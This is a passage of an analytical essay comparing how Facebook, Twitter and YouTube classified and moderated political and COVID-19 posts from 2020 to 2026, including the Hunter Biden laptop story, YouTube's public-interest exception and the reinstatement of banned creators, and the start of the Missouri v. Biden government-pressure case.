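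Facebook's reading was plausible, but a president can announce the use of force and glorify it in the same sentence. Twitter worried that people might take the line as encouragement to shoot looters themselves, and the public's need to know about troop deployments doesn't address that concern. But if Twitter took the line as seriously as its notice implied, its own criteria gave it some reason to remove the tweet altogether. The best defence of leaving it up is that the line was a threat or a prediction and did not tell anyone to do anything.

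Some Facebook employees staged a virtual walkout on 1 June. Speaking to staff the next day, Zuckerberg defended the decision, as Fortune (2020) reported. He told them his first reaction to Trump's post had been "disgust" and that Facebook was re-examining its policy on politicians' posts about state force, according to Fox Business' *Facebook's Zuckerberg felt 'disgust' over Trump looting post*. On 26 June he announced that Facebook would label some posts and remove others that encouraged violence. Georgetown Free Speech Project's *Facebook employees stage virtual walkout after Zuckerberg declines to act* presents this change as a response to the criticism. Facebook did not reclassify the May post.

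### Two COVID-19 posts, August and October 2020

On 5 August Trump's Facebook account posted a clip from a telephone interview with Fox News in which he said children were "almost immune" to COVID-19. Facebook removed it. It was the first time the company had taken down anything from Trump's account under its coronavirus rules, according to Axios' *Facebook, Twitter take down Trump post saying kids are immune to coronavirus* (2020).

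Facebook gave politicians latitude, but not for harmful health misinformation. *Facebook deletes a Trump post for first time ever* (Ortutay, 2020) quotes the company's explanation that Trump's video falsely claimed "that a group of people is immune from COVID-19". Trump had said that children were "almost" immune, and the explanation left out that word. The omission may not matter much, because a parent who hears that children are almost immune may well relax precautions. But it suggests that Facebook was matching the video to a type of claim it already banned, without weighing Trump's exact words.

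Twitter acted later that evening against a different account, Team Trump, which belonged to Trump's re-election campaign. Trump's own tweet had only reshared a video from that account. Twitter made the campaign delete its tweet before it could post again, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported. On this occasion the companies agreed that the video was health misinformation and should be removed.

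Two months later, Facebook and Twitter imposed different penalties on a post by Trump. On 6 October, having just spent three days in hospital with COVID-19, he compared the disease with flu. He wrote that flu sometimes killed over 100,000 people a year, asked whether the country was going to close down for it, and said Americans were learning to live with COVID, "in most populations far less lethal!!!"

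Facebook took down Trump's COVID-19 post after users had shared it about 26,000 times, according to Virgin Islands News Online's *Facebook removes Trump COVID-19 post, Twitter hides similar tweet* (2020). A spokesman said the company removed incorrect information about the severity of the disease. About half an hour later, Twitter found that Trump's similar tweet broke its COVID-19 rules but left it up in the public interest, Axios' *Facebook and Twitter take action against misleading Trump post* (2020) reported. Twitter hid the tweet behind a notice and limited how people could share it.

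CBS News' *Trump post downplaying COVID-19 compared to flu is removed by Facebook* compared the claim with official figures. Flu had killed between 12,000 and 61,000 Americans a year since 2010, while COVID-19 had killed more than 210,000 in eight months. Those totals refute Trump's figure for flu. They are weaker evidence of how lethal each disease was, which also depends on how many people caught it and how old they were. Trump's comparison might have been defensible for young children, but he applied it to "most populations", and it was not defensible for most people.

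The flu post was also more openly political than the interview clip, because it was mainly about whether to close down the country, a live issue in the election. Twitter's exception let voters judge that argument, with a warning attached, while Facebook removed the argument along with the false comparison. Twitter's approach seems better suited to this post, particularly because the author was the president and the election was four weeks away. But a reader could click through the warning and believe the claim anyway.

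Twitter was less consistent than Facebook between August and October. One possible reason is that the October tweet came from the president's own account and the August video from his campaign's. Another is that telling parents their children are almost immune encourages risk-taking more directly than a comparison with flu does.

Facebook's decisions followed its written policies more closely, but they are hard to reconcile as judgements about danger. In May, Zuckerberg defended leaving posts up unless they would cause an "imminent risk of specific harms or dangers spelled out in clear policies". Facebook had a clear rule about the severity of COVID-19, and its rule on incitement could allow statements about state force. The wording of those rules can justify both removing the post that compared COVID-19 with flu and leaving up the one about shooting looters. But the post about shooting looters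 appeared in the middle of the unrest, and it was surely at least as likely to cause imminent harm as the comparison with flu.

### The New York Post's laptop story

At 5 a.m. Eastern time on 14 October 2020, twenty days before the presidential election, the New York Post published a story based on emails from a laptop attributed to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Hunter Biden had joined the board of Burisma, a Ukrainian gas company, while his father was vice-president. According to the Post, the emails showed that he had introduced his father to an adviser to the company. The newspaper said he had abandoned the laptop at a repair shop, and it printed a subpoena showing that the FBI had taken the laptop.

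Both companies had spent months preparing for something that looked like this. Russian military intelligence had hacked Democratic emails and leaked them during the 2016 presidential campaign. Yoel Roth, the head of Twitter's site integrity team, declared under oath in December 2020 that federal agencies had told the industry in meetings to expect another "hack-and-leak" operation before the election. He had also heard rumours in those meetings that it would involve Hunter Biden, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2021). Roth later testified that this rumour came from another technology company, not the FBI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Top Twitter executive reveals key information on Hunter Biden censorship decision*.

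#### 14 October: two categories in one morning

Much of what is known about events at Facebook that morning comes from *Election Interference* (2024), a report by the Republican majority staff of the House Judiciary Committee. Its commentary is partisan and presents the FBI's warnings as a plan to discredit a true story in advance, but the internal messages it reproduces are still useful.

At 8:37 a.m. a Facebook employee wrote that the story was "pretty much exactly what we pregamed". Employees also recognised that they had nowhere near enough evidence of a foreign operation. Facebook had recently written a policy for hacked and leaked material, but it had no evidence of a hack, so it used its general misinformation rules instead. By 10:40 a.m. staff were queuing the story for fact-checkers and demoting it in the meantime. The 50 percent demotion lasted seven days. Facebook's automated systems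 had not flagged the story, so managers on the Trust and Safety team imposed the penalty manually.

Twitter's staff were uncertain too. At 8:51 a.m. Roth wrote that the story "isn't clearly violative" of the hacked-materials policy or of anything else, according to the transcript of the House Oversight Committee's *Protecting Speech from Government Interference and Social Media Bias, Part I* (2023). By 10:12 he was citing a consensus among experts that it looked a lot like a hack-and-leak. In 2023 a congressman asked him who the experts were. Roth could not name them without his old emails, but recalled that his team had been following cybersecurity specialists' tweets.

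Roth's team passed the decision up to the leaders of Twitter's trust and safety department. They classified the story as hacked materials, and also as private information because its images contained personal email addresses and phone numbers. Twitter blocked links to the story, even in private messages. Anyone who had already shared it, including the newspaper and the White House press secretary, Kayleigh McEnany, had to delete the tweet before posting again. Users could still describe and discuss the story's contents.

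Both companies asked the FBI for help that day. Two FBI employees later testified that an FBI analyst told Twitter something to the effect that the laptop was real, before an FBI lawyer cut off the conversation. Facebook officially received "no comment", but its staff learned through an informal channel that the FBI had the laptop and was reviewing it as part of a criminal matter.

#### 15 to 30 October: Twitter's reversal

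Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, had already called it "unacceptable" to block the links without explaining why, as Engadget reported. On 15 October Vijaya Gadde, who ran Twitter's legal and policy teams, announced that the company would stop removing hacked content unless hackers or people working with them shared it directly. Twitter would add labels giving context to other tweets containing such material. Gadde said the old rule could have unintended consequences for journalists and whistleblowers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Twitter announces updated policies regarding ‘hacked materials’ following Biden debacle* (2020).

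Twitter did not unblock the story immediately after the announcement. A spokesman said the block would continue, Bloomberg's *Twitter Revises Hacked Documents Policy After N.Y. Post Dispute* reported, and Verdict (2020) attributes this to the rules on private personal information. Twitter had dropped one of its two justifications for the block but briefly kept the block in place. On Friday 16 October, the New York Times reported that Twitter had stopped blocking the link. Dorsey said that "straight blocking of URLs was wrong", according to DW's *Twitter backs down in NY Post Hunter Biden row* (2020).

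Other users could now share the New York Post's story, but the Post itself could not. Twitter's practice was not to apply new rules to old decisions, so it still required the Post to delete six tweets from 14 October. The New Daily's *Twitter backs down over New York Post account* (2020) reported that the Post refused. The demand did almost nothing to protect anyone, because the Post could have deleted the tweets and posted identical ones a minute later. For the Post, deleting them would have looked like admitting a violation.

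Republican lawmakers criticised Dorsey over the dispute in the last week of October. On Friday 30 October Twitter began to allow appeals against decisions made under a policy it had since changed, if the account in question had prompted the change, according to Axios' *Twitter unlocks New York Post's account* (2020). The Post could tweet again after 16 days. The new right of appeal was narrow, and an ordinary user whose penalty under the old rule had caused no national argument would not obviously have qualified.

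#### What the executives said later

In February 2023 the House Oversight Committee questioned several former Twitter executives about the episode. In *Statement of Yoel Roth, PhD*, Roth (2023) told the committee that Twitter had made a mistake. He had recommended a milder step, stopping Twitter's algorithms from recommending the story while staff tried to learn more. The hacked-materials policy had no such option, so the company followed it strictly and blocked the links. Roth does not seem to have opposed the block strongly. The Daily Wire reported other testimony in which he said he had learned of the decision from his superior, Del Harvey, and "didn't disagree with it enough to object".

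Gadde (2023), in *Written Statement of Vijaya Gadde*, agreed that the first decision was wrong and said Twitter should have reinstated the Post's account immediately. She also testified that the new rule immediately allowed people to tweet the original articles. This does not quite match what Twitter said at the time, when its spokesman was still defending the block on privacy grounds.

Facebook took longer to express regret. Zuckerberg conceded in a 2024 letter to Congress that the company should not have demoted the story.

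#### Did either category fit?

The executives' best defence is that they had to act before they could know where the story came from. Its subject and timing matched the warnings. If it had been a Russian operation, waiting for proof would have repeated the failure of 2016, when the details came out only after the vote. Roth made this argument to Congress and added, correctly, that the right response to a suspected but unconfirmed attack isn't obvious. The emails later turned out to be authentic, but that alone doesn't make the suspicion unreasonable.

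However, the suspicion was mainly about where the emails came from, and Facebook penalised the story under a category that concerns whether a post is true. Hacked documents are often genuine, so evidence of a hack would have done little to show that the story was misinformation, and Facebook had already concluded that it lacked such evidence. It did have some reason to doubt the story, because an internal email in September had warned of "real or manufactured" evidence about the Bidens and Ukraine, and leakers can mix forgeries with real documents. That was a good reason to ask fact-checkers to review the story, but a weak reason to halve its distribution before they had done so.

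Twitter's main rule, against hacked material, at least fit its suspicion that the material was hacked. The rule at the time banned anyone from posting such material or linking to it, and Twitter had used it earlier that year to block links to leaked police files. Roth testified that the rule did not require an official finding of a hack, and Twitter had no specific information from the government. Critics, including the Heritage Foundation in *FEC Needs To Reopen Twitter Probe*, object that there was no evidence of hacking, since the Post had explained where the laptop came from. This objection goes slightly too far, because a repair shop would have been a convenient cover story for a hacker and Twitter did not have to take the newspaper's word for it. But the rule applied to hacked material, and Twitter enforced it against material that only resembled hacked material.

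The rule was also a poor fit for a newspaper. Roth said it was meant to stop hacking groups from using Twitter to launder stolen documents, and was never meant to censor news. Barring reporters from linking to documents of disputed origin would ban much ordinary investigative journalism. Gadde's new rule dealt with this by treating material differently depending on who shared it. Under that rule, the Post's tweets could have received at most a label, unless the newspaper had been working with hackers.

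The private information category fitted the facts best, since the images showed email addresses and phone numbers, but it has received the least attention. The obvious remedy was to ask the Post to black them out, and a privacy rule does not justify keeping the rest of the story from readers.

Suspicion that was reasonable at first also became less so over time. By the evening of 14 October, Facebook's staff knew that the FBI had the laptop, and an executive had remarked that this might explain why nobody in the Biden campaign was denying its authenticity. An FBI official later told representatives of both companies that the bureau had nothing to suggest a hack or a leak. Facebook still left its demotion in place for the full seven days. Reasonable suspicion is a fairly good defence for the first hours but a poor one for the following week, and it does not justify Twitter's treatment of the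 Post's account after 15 October.

Republicans have offered a simpler explanation, that both companies wanted Biden to win. Their best evidence from Facebook is a message in which Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, said the decision could "colour the way an incoming Biden administration views us". The message shows that Clegg had the political consequences in mind, but not that they determined the decision. The Federal Election Commission examined whether Twitter had in effect made an illegal contribution to Biden's campaign, and in August 2021 it voted 6–0 that there was no reason to believe it had. The commission accepted that Twitter had acted for commercial reasons, but it was applying campaign-finance law and did not have to decide whether the hacked-materials rule covered the story.

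The practical effect of these decisions is harder to establish. Democrats at the 2023 hearing stressed that people kept discussing the story everywhere, including on Twitter. The Judiciary Committee's staff counted more than 30 million votes cast during the week Facebook demoted the story, but that count doesn't show how many of those voters would otherwise have seen it or changed their minds. Twitter's block was the harsher penalty and caused most of the outrage, partly because anyone who tried to share the link ran into it, while Facebook users who never saw the story in their feeds had no way of knowing why.

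Facebook's penalty was close to the one Roth had wanted at Twitter. Facebook could impose it because its misinformation rules allowed a temporary demotion, while Twitter's hacked-materials rule offered only a block. In May, by contrast, Twitter had been able to hide Trump's post, while Facebook could only remove it or leave it alone.

| Post | Facebook: category and outcome | Twitter: category and outcome | Who decided | Who reversed it |
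|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump on looting and shooting, 28–29 May | Warning of state action; left up | Glorifying violence, with the public-interest exception; hidden behind a notice | Zuckerberg defended Facebook's decision; Twitter's safety team announced its own | Nobody |
| Trump on children as "almost immune", 5 August | Harmful health misinformation; removed | COVID-19 misinformation; campaign account had to delete the video | Each company, through a spokesperson | Nobody |
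| Trump on COVID-19 and flu, 6 October | Harmful health misinformation; removed | COVID-19 misinformation, with the public-interest exception; hidden behind a notice, sharing limited | Each company | Nobody |
| New York Post laptop story, 14 October | Possible misinformation; 50 percent demotion for seven days pending a fact-check | Hacked materials and private information; links blocked, accounts locked | Trust and safety managers at each company | Facebook: nobody, the demotion expired. Twitter: the company itself, which changed the rule on 15 October, had unblocked the link by the 16th and unlocked the Post on the 30th |

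## YouTube and the public-interest exception, 2020–2025

YouTube belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. By October 2020 it had removed roughly 200,000 videos in its campaign against COVID-19 misinformation, according to testimony quoted by Raskin (2025), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee. That December it began removing claims that fraud had decided the presidential election. Much of this material could now stay up because YouTube has dropped some of its rules and widened an exception to those it kept. It has also begun letting some banned creators back.

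### The ban on election-fraud claims

For five weeks after the US presidential election of 3 November 2020, YouTube let people claim that fraud had decided it. Its rules already barred such claims about past presidential elections, but it treated this one as unfinished while officials were finalising the count. The "safe harbor" deadline, by which states are expected to settle disputes over their results, fell on 8 December. YouTube announced the next day, in *Supporting the 2020 U.S. election*, that enough states had certified their results to determine a winner. It would remove any video uploaded from that day on that alleged widespread fraud or errors, such as software glitches, had changed the outcome. News coverage and commentary could stay up with enough context.

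A video uploaded on 8 December could therefore stay up, while an identical one uploaded a day later had to be removed. Tying the cutoff to certification let YouTube rely on an outside authority, as Facebook did with the WHO, and avoid ruling on an unfinished count.

YouTube lifted the ban on 2 June 2023, after removing tens of thousands of videos. In *An update on our approach to US election misinformation*, it conceded that the removals curbed some misinformation but said they could also curtail political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence or other real-world harm". It wanted to allow debate during the 2024 campaign, even if it was based on "disproven assumptions". When Axios asked how YouTube had reached its judgement about harm, a spokesperson referred it back to the statement (Axios, *Scoop*, 2023).

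YouTube had banned the election claims because the result was settled. It lifted the ban because of doubts about harm, though it still regarded the claims as false. Facebook, by contrast, had dropped its ban on the claim that the virus was man-made because of doubts about the facts. YouTube's argument is reasonable, since a video about a two-year-old election is less likely to set off violence than one posted during the count. But the company published none of its evidence from tens of thousands of removals, so outsiders could not check its conclusion against that evidence.

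YouTube's ban on election fraud claims lasted longer outside the United States. YouTube had extended it to Germany's 2021 election and to Brazilian presidential elections. According to YouTube's log of policy changes, from 31 January 2025 the ban covered only the Brazilian elections of 2014, 2018 and 2022. If removing fraud claims curtails political speech in the United States, it presumably does so in Brazil too, and YouTube gives no reason in the log for treating the two countries differently.

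YouTube's current *Elections misinformation policies* no longer mention fraud claims about any country, although YouTube notes that its list is incomplete. Americans can now say on YouTube that the 2020 election was stolen. The policies still forbid misleading people about how, when or where to vote, or who can vote, and making false claims that could materially discourage voting. They also forbid false claims that a candidate or sitting official is ineligible because of age, citizenship or death, and calls to obstruct an election, for instance by creating long queues at polling places.

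### The COVID-19 rules

Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, told CNN in April 2020 that "anything that would go against World Health Organization recommendations" would break its policy. The quotation appears in *Is YouTube Still Running Cover For Fauci?* (Navarro, 2026), a hostile opinion piece by a former Trump White House adviser. Taken literally, Wojcicki's test was much broader than Facebook's, which was imminent harm. YouTube's written policy refers to a "serious risk of egregious harm", but it identifies forbidden claims mostly by whether they contradict health authorities.

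YouTube extended its rules to claims about COVID-19 vaccines in October 2020, and to claims about all approved vaccines in September 2021. In August 2023 it merged dozens of medical rules into three groups, covering prevention, treatment and denial of a disease (YouTube, 2023). Each group still had separate entries for COVID-19. An earlier version of YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* barred people from promoting ivermectin or hydroxychloroquine against the disease, promising a guaranteed cure, denying that anyone had died of it, or claiming that any group was immune.

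YouTube had dropped those separate COVID-19 rules by December 2024, according to the letter from Alphabet's lawyers that Deseret News covered. Its log doesn't record a change to them until March 2025. To explain the change, the company cites evolving guidance from health authorities in the log and "the reduced burden of disease" in its current policy. The second reason resembles the one Meta gave when it ended most of its own COVID-19 removals. It better justifies allowing claims about masks than allowing the claim that the disease never existed, which is still false.

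YouTube kept its general medical rules and extended them to cancer treatments in 2023 and, in October 2025, to false claims that tobacco or nicotine is harmless. The current *Medical misinformation policy* still bans claims that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, that vaccines contain tracking devices, and that they alter a person's genes. These bans cover any approved vaccine, including those for COVID-19, but YouTube no longer has a specific rule against recommending ivermectin for COVID-19.

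YouTube's older policy compared claims with guidance from local health authorities or the WHO, while the current one mentions only local health authorities. This ties the category of health misinformation more closely to national politics. YouTube says its policies may change when official guidance does, so a government that revised its vaccine advice could eventually change what counts as misinformation there.

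### From educational context to public interest

YouTube has long allowed some rule-breaking videos to stay up if they have educational, documentary, scientific or artistic (EDSA) value. For example, a documentary on the Second World War may include Nazi speeches if it gives the history and does not endorse them. Reviewers first decide whether a video breaks a rule, then whether its context justifies an exception, so a video allowed under EDSA still counts as misinformation or harassment under the rules.

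The exception used to be hard to get for medical claims. In 2020, YouTube set out the terms in *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content*. It said it applied its rules regardless of a speaker's position and did not automatically exempt news broadcasts or conference footage. It held COVID-19 misinformation, hate speech and graphic violence to a stricter standard. The context had to be in the sound or pictures, not just the title, and viewers had to be able to tell that the creator was not promoting the false claim. A video in which someone said COVID-19 did not exist could stay up only if it also refuted the claim or gave more weight to the medical consensus.

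Recordings of public meetings often fail that test because councils film whatever residents say during public comment, without adding a medical response. During the pandemic, YouTube removed videos of local council meetings for medical misinformation. It also removed a discussion between Florida governor Ron DeSantis and a panel of scientists. Navarro says YouTube removed it in April 2021 because the panel said children should not wear masks. The panellists included Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, who had together written a declaration against general lockdowns.

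YouTube had more reason for concern about this recording than about an ordinary video, because parents might well act on advice from a governor and three professors. But the recording also showed an elected official hearing the advice behind a policy, and YouTube's rules at the time gave no weight to the public's interest in seeing that. Floridians who opposed the policy had as much reason to watch as those who agreed with it.

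In its August 2023 announcement, YouTube began to treat a speaker's position as a reason to keep a video up. It named public interest as one element of the exception and said it might allow a video of a public hearing, or remarks by a national candidate on the campaign trail, even if they disputed health guidance. Before the 2024 election, it went further and permitted clips of candidates who broke its rules, according to training material that The New York Times obtained.

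### From a quarter of a video to half

On 18 December 2024, YouTube gave its moderators new guidance without announcing it. The New York Times revealed the guidance in 2025, in a report that The Star republished as *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos*. Moderators had previously removed a public-interest video if a quarter of it broke the rules, but the new guidance let such a video stay up if no more than half of it did.

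A 60-minute public-interest video with 20 rule-breaking minutes would exceed the old limit for its length, which was 15 minutes, but not the new one, which is 30.

| 60-minute video, 20 minutes of violations | Before 18 December 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| In the public interest | Removal, because 20 minutes is over the 15-minute limit | Can stay up, because 20 minutes is under the 30-minute limit |
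| Not in the public interest | Removal | Removal |

In the first row, the new limit changes the result only for videos with between 15 and 30 minutes of violations. A video with 10 minutes of violations passes under both limits, and one with 40 fails under both. The second row applies only if the video has no other educational or artistic context that would allow it to stay up.

A percentage limit also favours long videos. A three-hour podcast can now contain up to 90 minutes of violations, up from 45 under the old limit. If 20 minutes of a 35-minute video broke the rules, the creator could bring it under the limit by adding ten minutes of harmless political talk, without removing any false claims.

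The limit applies only to videos considered to be in the public interest, a category YouTube defined very broadly. It included videos that discuss or debate elections, ideologies, movements, race, gender, sexuality, abortion, immigration, censorship and other issues. YouTube also told moderators to lean against restriction when "freedom of expression value may outweigh harm risk", and to take doubtful videos to their superiors instead of removing them. For many videos, this instruction probably matters more than the percentage, because it gives busy moderators a reason to leave a video alone when they are unsure.

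### Three videos from the training material

YouTube showed its staff real decisions made under the new approach. One concerned a user's video about Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, titled "RFK Jr. Delivers SLEDGEHAMMER Blows to Gene-Altering JABS". The video falsely claimed that COVID vaccines alter people's genes. YouTube's trust and safety team agreed that this broke the medical rules but kept the video up, judging that the public interest outweighed the risk of harm.

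According to The Star, the team considered the video newsworthy because it covered Kennedy's recent actions on COVID vaccines and mentioned Vice-President JD Vance, Elon Musk and the broadcaster Megyn Kelly. The creator also discussed a university study and showed headlines about people who had suffered side effects, "signaling this is a highly debated topic". The team judged the risk of harm to be low because the creator never explicitly told viewers not to get vaccinated.

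The first reason is good, because a health secretary's decisions about vaccines are public business and people who discuss them will repeat false claims. The others are weaker. Mentioning Musk does not make a claim about genes more useful to voters. The number of people who argue about a claim is a poor measure of whether viewers need to hear it unrebutted, and using it would give a false claim more protection the further it spreads. The finding on harm is the least convincing, because a viewer who believes that an injection will alter their genes doesn't need to be told to refuse it. The video later disappeared from YouTube for unclear reasons.

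The second video, a 43-minute discussion of Senate hearings for President Trump's cabinet appointees, contained a slur about a transgender person. The trust and safety team found a single violation of the harassment rule against "malicious expression against an identifiable individual" and left the video up. The team's reason concerns only how much of the video broke the rule, and the rest of the video does not lessen the harm to the person insulted. Removing a long political discussion over one word would have been severe, but YouTube could have asked the creator to cut the word.

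In the third video, two South Korean commentators talked for more than three hours about Yoon Suk Yeol, the country's former president. About halfway through, one of them imagined Yoon lying face up in a guillotine so that he could see the blade coming. The team approved the video because most of it was about Yoon's impeachment and arrest. It rated the risk of harm low because "the wish for execution by guillotine is not feasible".

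That was probably the right decision, but the reason given for it was odd, since someone who wants to hurt a politician doesn't need a guillotine. A better argument is that the image was so theatrical that few viewers would take it as a suggestion.

The slur and the guillotine remark took up far less than a quarter of their videos, so the old limit would not have required removing the videos either. The team kept them up because it judged the surrounding discussion valuable and the harm small. By the same reasoning, the council meetings and the DeSantis panel would almost certainly stay up today. The case for keeping them is stronger than for the Kennedy video because they showed public officials at work, while the Kennedy video was one user's commentary on an official.

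### Objections, and what YouTube has published

Imran Ahmed, who runs the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, told The New York Times that platforms were in "a rapid race to the bottom", saving money on moderation while keeping more content online to hold users' attention. Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher at Boston University, also suspected a commercial motive. In BU Today's *YouTube Is the Latest Media Platform to Loosen Content Moderation*, she asked what would happen to an hour-long video with a two-minute passage saying that everyone of a certain religion should die.

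Two minutes is about 3 percent of an hour, so that video would have passed the old limit too. Amazeen's example is an objection to measuring violations by length at all. Whether the objection holds depends on whether moderators judge the harm of the passage separately, as the guidance allows. A call to kill people for their religion should fail that judgement. But the same judgement produced a low harm rating for the claim that vaccines alter genes, so it is a weak safeguard on its own.

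Nicole Bell, a YouTube spokesperson, replied that the definition of public interest "is always evolving" and that the company still aimed to limit "egregious harm". Thubron reports in *YouTube relaxes moderation rules to allow more controversial content* that YouTube also said the exceptions apply to a small fraction of its videos and stop it from removing an hours-long news podcast over one short violent clip. The podcast example is a good argument for having an exception, but not for raising the limit from a quarter to half, because one short clip would have been well under a quarter of the podcast.

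YouTube still enforces its rules. It removed 192,586 videos for hateful or abusive content in the first three months of 2025, 22 percent more than in the same period a year earlier. It does not publish a count of the videos it left up under the public-interest exception, whereas Meta publishes a yearly figure for its newsworthiness decisions.

The timing made many people suspect a political motive. The New York Times linked the new approach to Trump's return to the White House, though the guidance is dated a month before he took office. His victory may have influenced the December guidance, but it can't explain earlier steps such as YouTube's decision in 2023, under President Biden, to allow election-fraud claims again.

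Most of YouTube's published rules did not include the public-interest exception until a year after moderators received the guidance. In December 2025 YouTube added the exception to several sections of its Community Guidelines, including those on hate speech and misinformation, according to *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025). The examples were parliamentary proceedings, campaign speeches and debates over ongoing government actions. YouTube's advice to creators also mentions people who dispute health guidance at a public hearing. Some material, including bomb-making instructions and private home addresses, may not qualify whatever its context. The advice gives no percentages, so creators still can't tell how much of a video may break the rules before YouTube removes it.

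### Letting banned creators back

Retiring a rule did not automatically restore the channels that YouTube had closed under it. In a letter to the House Judiciary Committee on 23 September 2025, Alphabet's lawyers complained of pressure from the Biden administration. They also promised "an opportunity for all creators to rejoin the platform" if YouTube had terminated their channels for repeated violations of COVID-19 and election rules that no longer applied, as quoted in CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation*. Fox News named Dan Bongino, then deputy director of the FBI, and the podcaster Steve Bannon among those who might benefit. YouTube had banned Bongino in 2022 over claims about masks.

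Jim Jordan, the committee's Republican chairman, described the promise in broader terms than the lawyers had, writing that Google would let back "ALL creators" it had removed for political speech, according to Blaze Media's *YouTube offers 'second chances' to banned creators*. The conspiracy theorist Alex Jones and the far-right commentator Nick Fuentes promptly opened new channels. YouTube closed them within hours (Marcus, 2025, *Alex Jones and Nick Fuentes taken off YouTube hours after rejoining*). The company said that its scheme had not opened yet and that banned users still could not start new channels on their own.

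On 9 October 2025, YouTube began letting creators who had lost a channel apply for a new one. They can apply a year after the loss. The new channel starts without their old videos or subscribers, but they may re-upload videos that meet the current rules. YouTube considers how severe or persistent the violations were and whether the creator's conduct, on or off the platform, harmed its community. It excludes anyone it banned for copyright infringement or for breaking its rules on creators' conduct, and anyone who deleted their channel or Google account.

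A successful appeal helps a creator much more, because it restores the old channel. YouTube judges appeals by its current rules and considers whether it has since retired the rule the creator broke. But creators have only a year to appeal. For someone banned in 2021 for claiming election fraud, that year ended long before YouTube dropped the rule in 2023. Someone banned in early 2023 could have appealed that summer with a good case. It is hard to see why one should keep an audience and the other start over when both may have said the same thing.

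The results so far look uneven. According to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative content creators doubt YouTube’s free speech turnaround*, YouTube restored the old channel of the streamer Sneako after a three-year ban over COVID-19 rules, long after the normal appeal period had ended. Tim Gionet, known as Baked Alaska, got only a new channel, without his roughly 100,000 subscribers. YouTube told him it had banned the original for hate speech. Gionet disputes this and says YouTube fully restored other channels it had closed for the same violation.

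Sayer Ji, the founder of a health website, says in *How the “Disinformation Dozen” Became the First Wave* that YouTube reinstated him and the activist Rizza Islam and acknowledged that neither had broken its rules. If YouTube judged them by its current rules, as it does in appeals, this finding may not mean that the original bans were mistakes.

YouTube refused to let the Canadian commentator Lauren Chen return, telling her she was ineligible but not why. It had closed her channels in September 2024, after US prosecutors accused two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT of funnelling money to her company, TENET Media. Prosecutors did not charge the company or its founders. YouTube had closed the channels under its rules on political influence operations, which are still in force, so its September 2025 promise did not cover her.

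The promise also leaves out most people banned for false claims about vaccines, because YouTube still prohibits many of those claims. One of them, the vaccine opponent Joseph Mercola, had more than 300,000 subscribers when YouTube closed his channel in 2021. He began posting on YouTube again in March 2024, before the scheme existed, and by late 2025 his active channel had about 27,800 subscribers.

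Critics on both sides distrust the scheme. Android Authority complained in *YouTube will start letting the worst creators back on the platform* (2025) that the company seemed deliberately vague about who qualifies. Raskin thought the September letter read like "a coerced confession" and pointed out that within days YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspended account. Chen called the scheme "lip service" to free speech. YouTube says it enforces its policies consistently, whatever a creator's politics. It could support this claim by publishing how many creators have applied, how many it has accepted and which rules they had broken. As of August 2026, YouTube still described the scheme as a gradual pilot that some eligible creators could not yet use.

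Some conservatives believe that YouTube now hides videos it would once have removed. Navarro complains that an interview about his book on Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known adviser on the pandemic, drew 21,248 views in five days, while the programme's previous ten episodes averaged about 170,000. The older episodes had been up for longer, and some guests are more popular than others, so the gap is weak evidence that YouTube demoted the interview. In February 2026 sixteen Republican state attorneys general asked YouTube whether it limits the reach of particular channels without telling their owners. They requested documents going back to 2019 on five conservative channels (Bird, Paxton, Cox and colleagues, 2026, *Attorneys General Letter*).

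## Missouri v. Biden: government pressure on platforms' misinformation labels

Alphabet's complaint about the Biden administration is part of a wider dispute over who really decided what counted as misinformation. In May 2022 Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of federal officials, claiming the officials had pushed platforms into suppressing speech the government disliked. The case, Missouri v. Biden, went to the Supreme Court as Murthy v. Missouri and ended in a settlement in March 2026, without a final ruling on whether the officials had broken the law.

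### Persuasion and coercion

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, not private companies. Facebook may remove a post it considers false, but an official may not force Facebook to remove protected speech. Officials can still argue with a platform, send it evidence and criticise it in public.

McFarland (2026), in *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends*, describes the leading recent precedent, National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that a New York financial regulator had coerced regulated companies into dropping the group because of its advocacy. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NRA.

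The line is harder to draw when nobody states a threat. In *Missouri v. Biden*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, used two tests, which the U.S. Supreme Court summarised in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Under these tests, officials coerce a company if they imply that it will be punished in some way for refusing. They "significantly encourage" it if they gain active, meaningful control over its decision, either by becoming entangled in how it decides or by helping to carry out the decision.

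An official who emails Facebook to say that a vaccine post is false, and attaches a study, is using persuasion. If the official adds that the White House is rethinking the platforms' legal protections, the email might be coercion, even without an explicit threat. If Facebook needs the official's approval to restore the post, the second test probably applies.

### What officials asked for in 2021

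Platforms invited some of the government's influence, often asking the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to check particular claims. In November 2021 Facebook worked with the CDC to add claims about children to its removal list, including that the COVID-19 vaccine "is not safe for kids". In such cases a government agency helped decide what was false, but only because Facebook had chosen to ask, so one could object to the arrangement without considering it coercion.

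The White House was more aggressive. In April 2021 one of the most-viewed vaccine posts on Facebook was a video in which the broadcaster Tucker Carlson questioned the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Facebook told the White House that the video didn't qualify for removal but that the company would demote it. Rob Flaherty, the White House director of digital strategy, disputed that classification, replying, "How was this not violative?" and asking what separated removal from demotion.

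Another argument concerned a fast-spreading meme suggesting that the vaccines might cause harm. It was apparently the one McFarland describes, in which Leonardo DiCaprio points at a television. A Facebook executive noted that Andy Slavitt, a White House adviser on COVID-19, was "outraged" that the company hadn't removed it. The executive had told Slavitt that removing such posts would seriously intrude on free expression.

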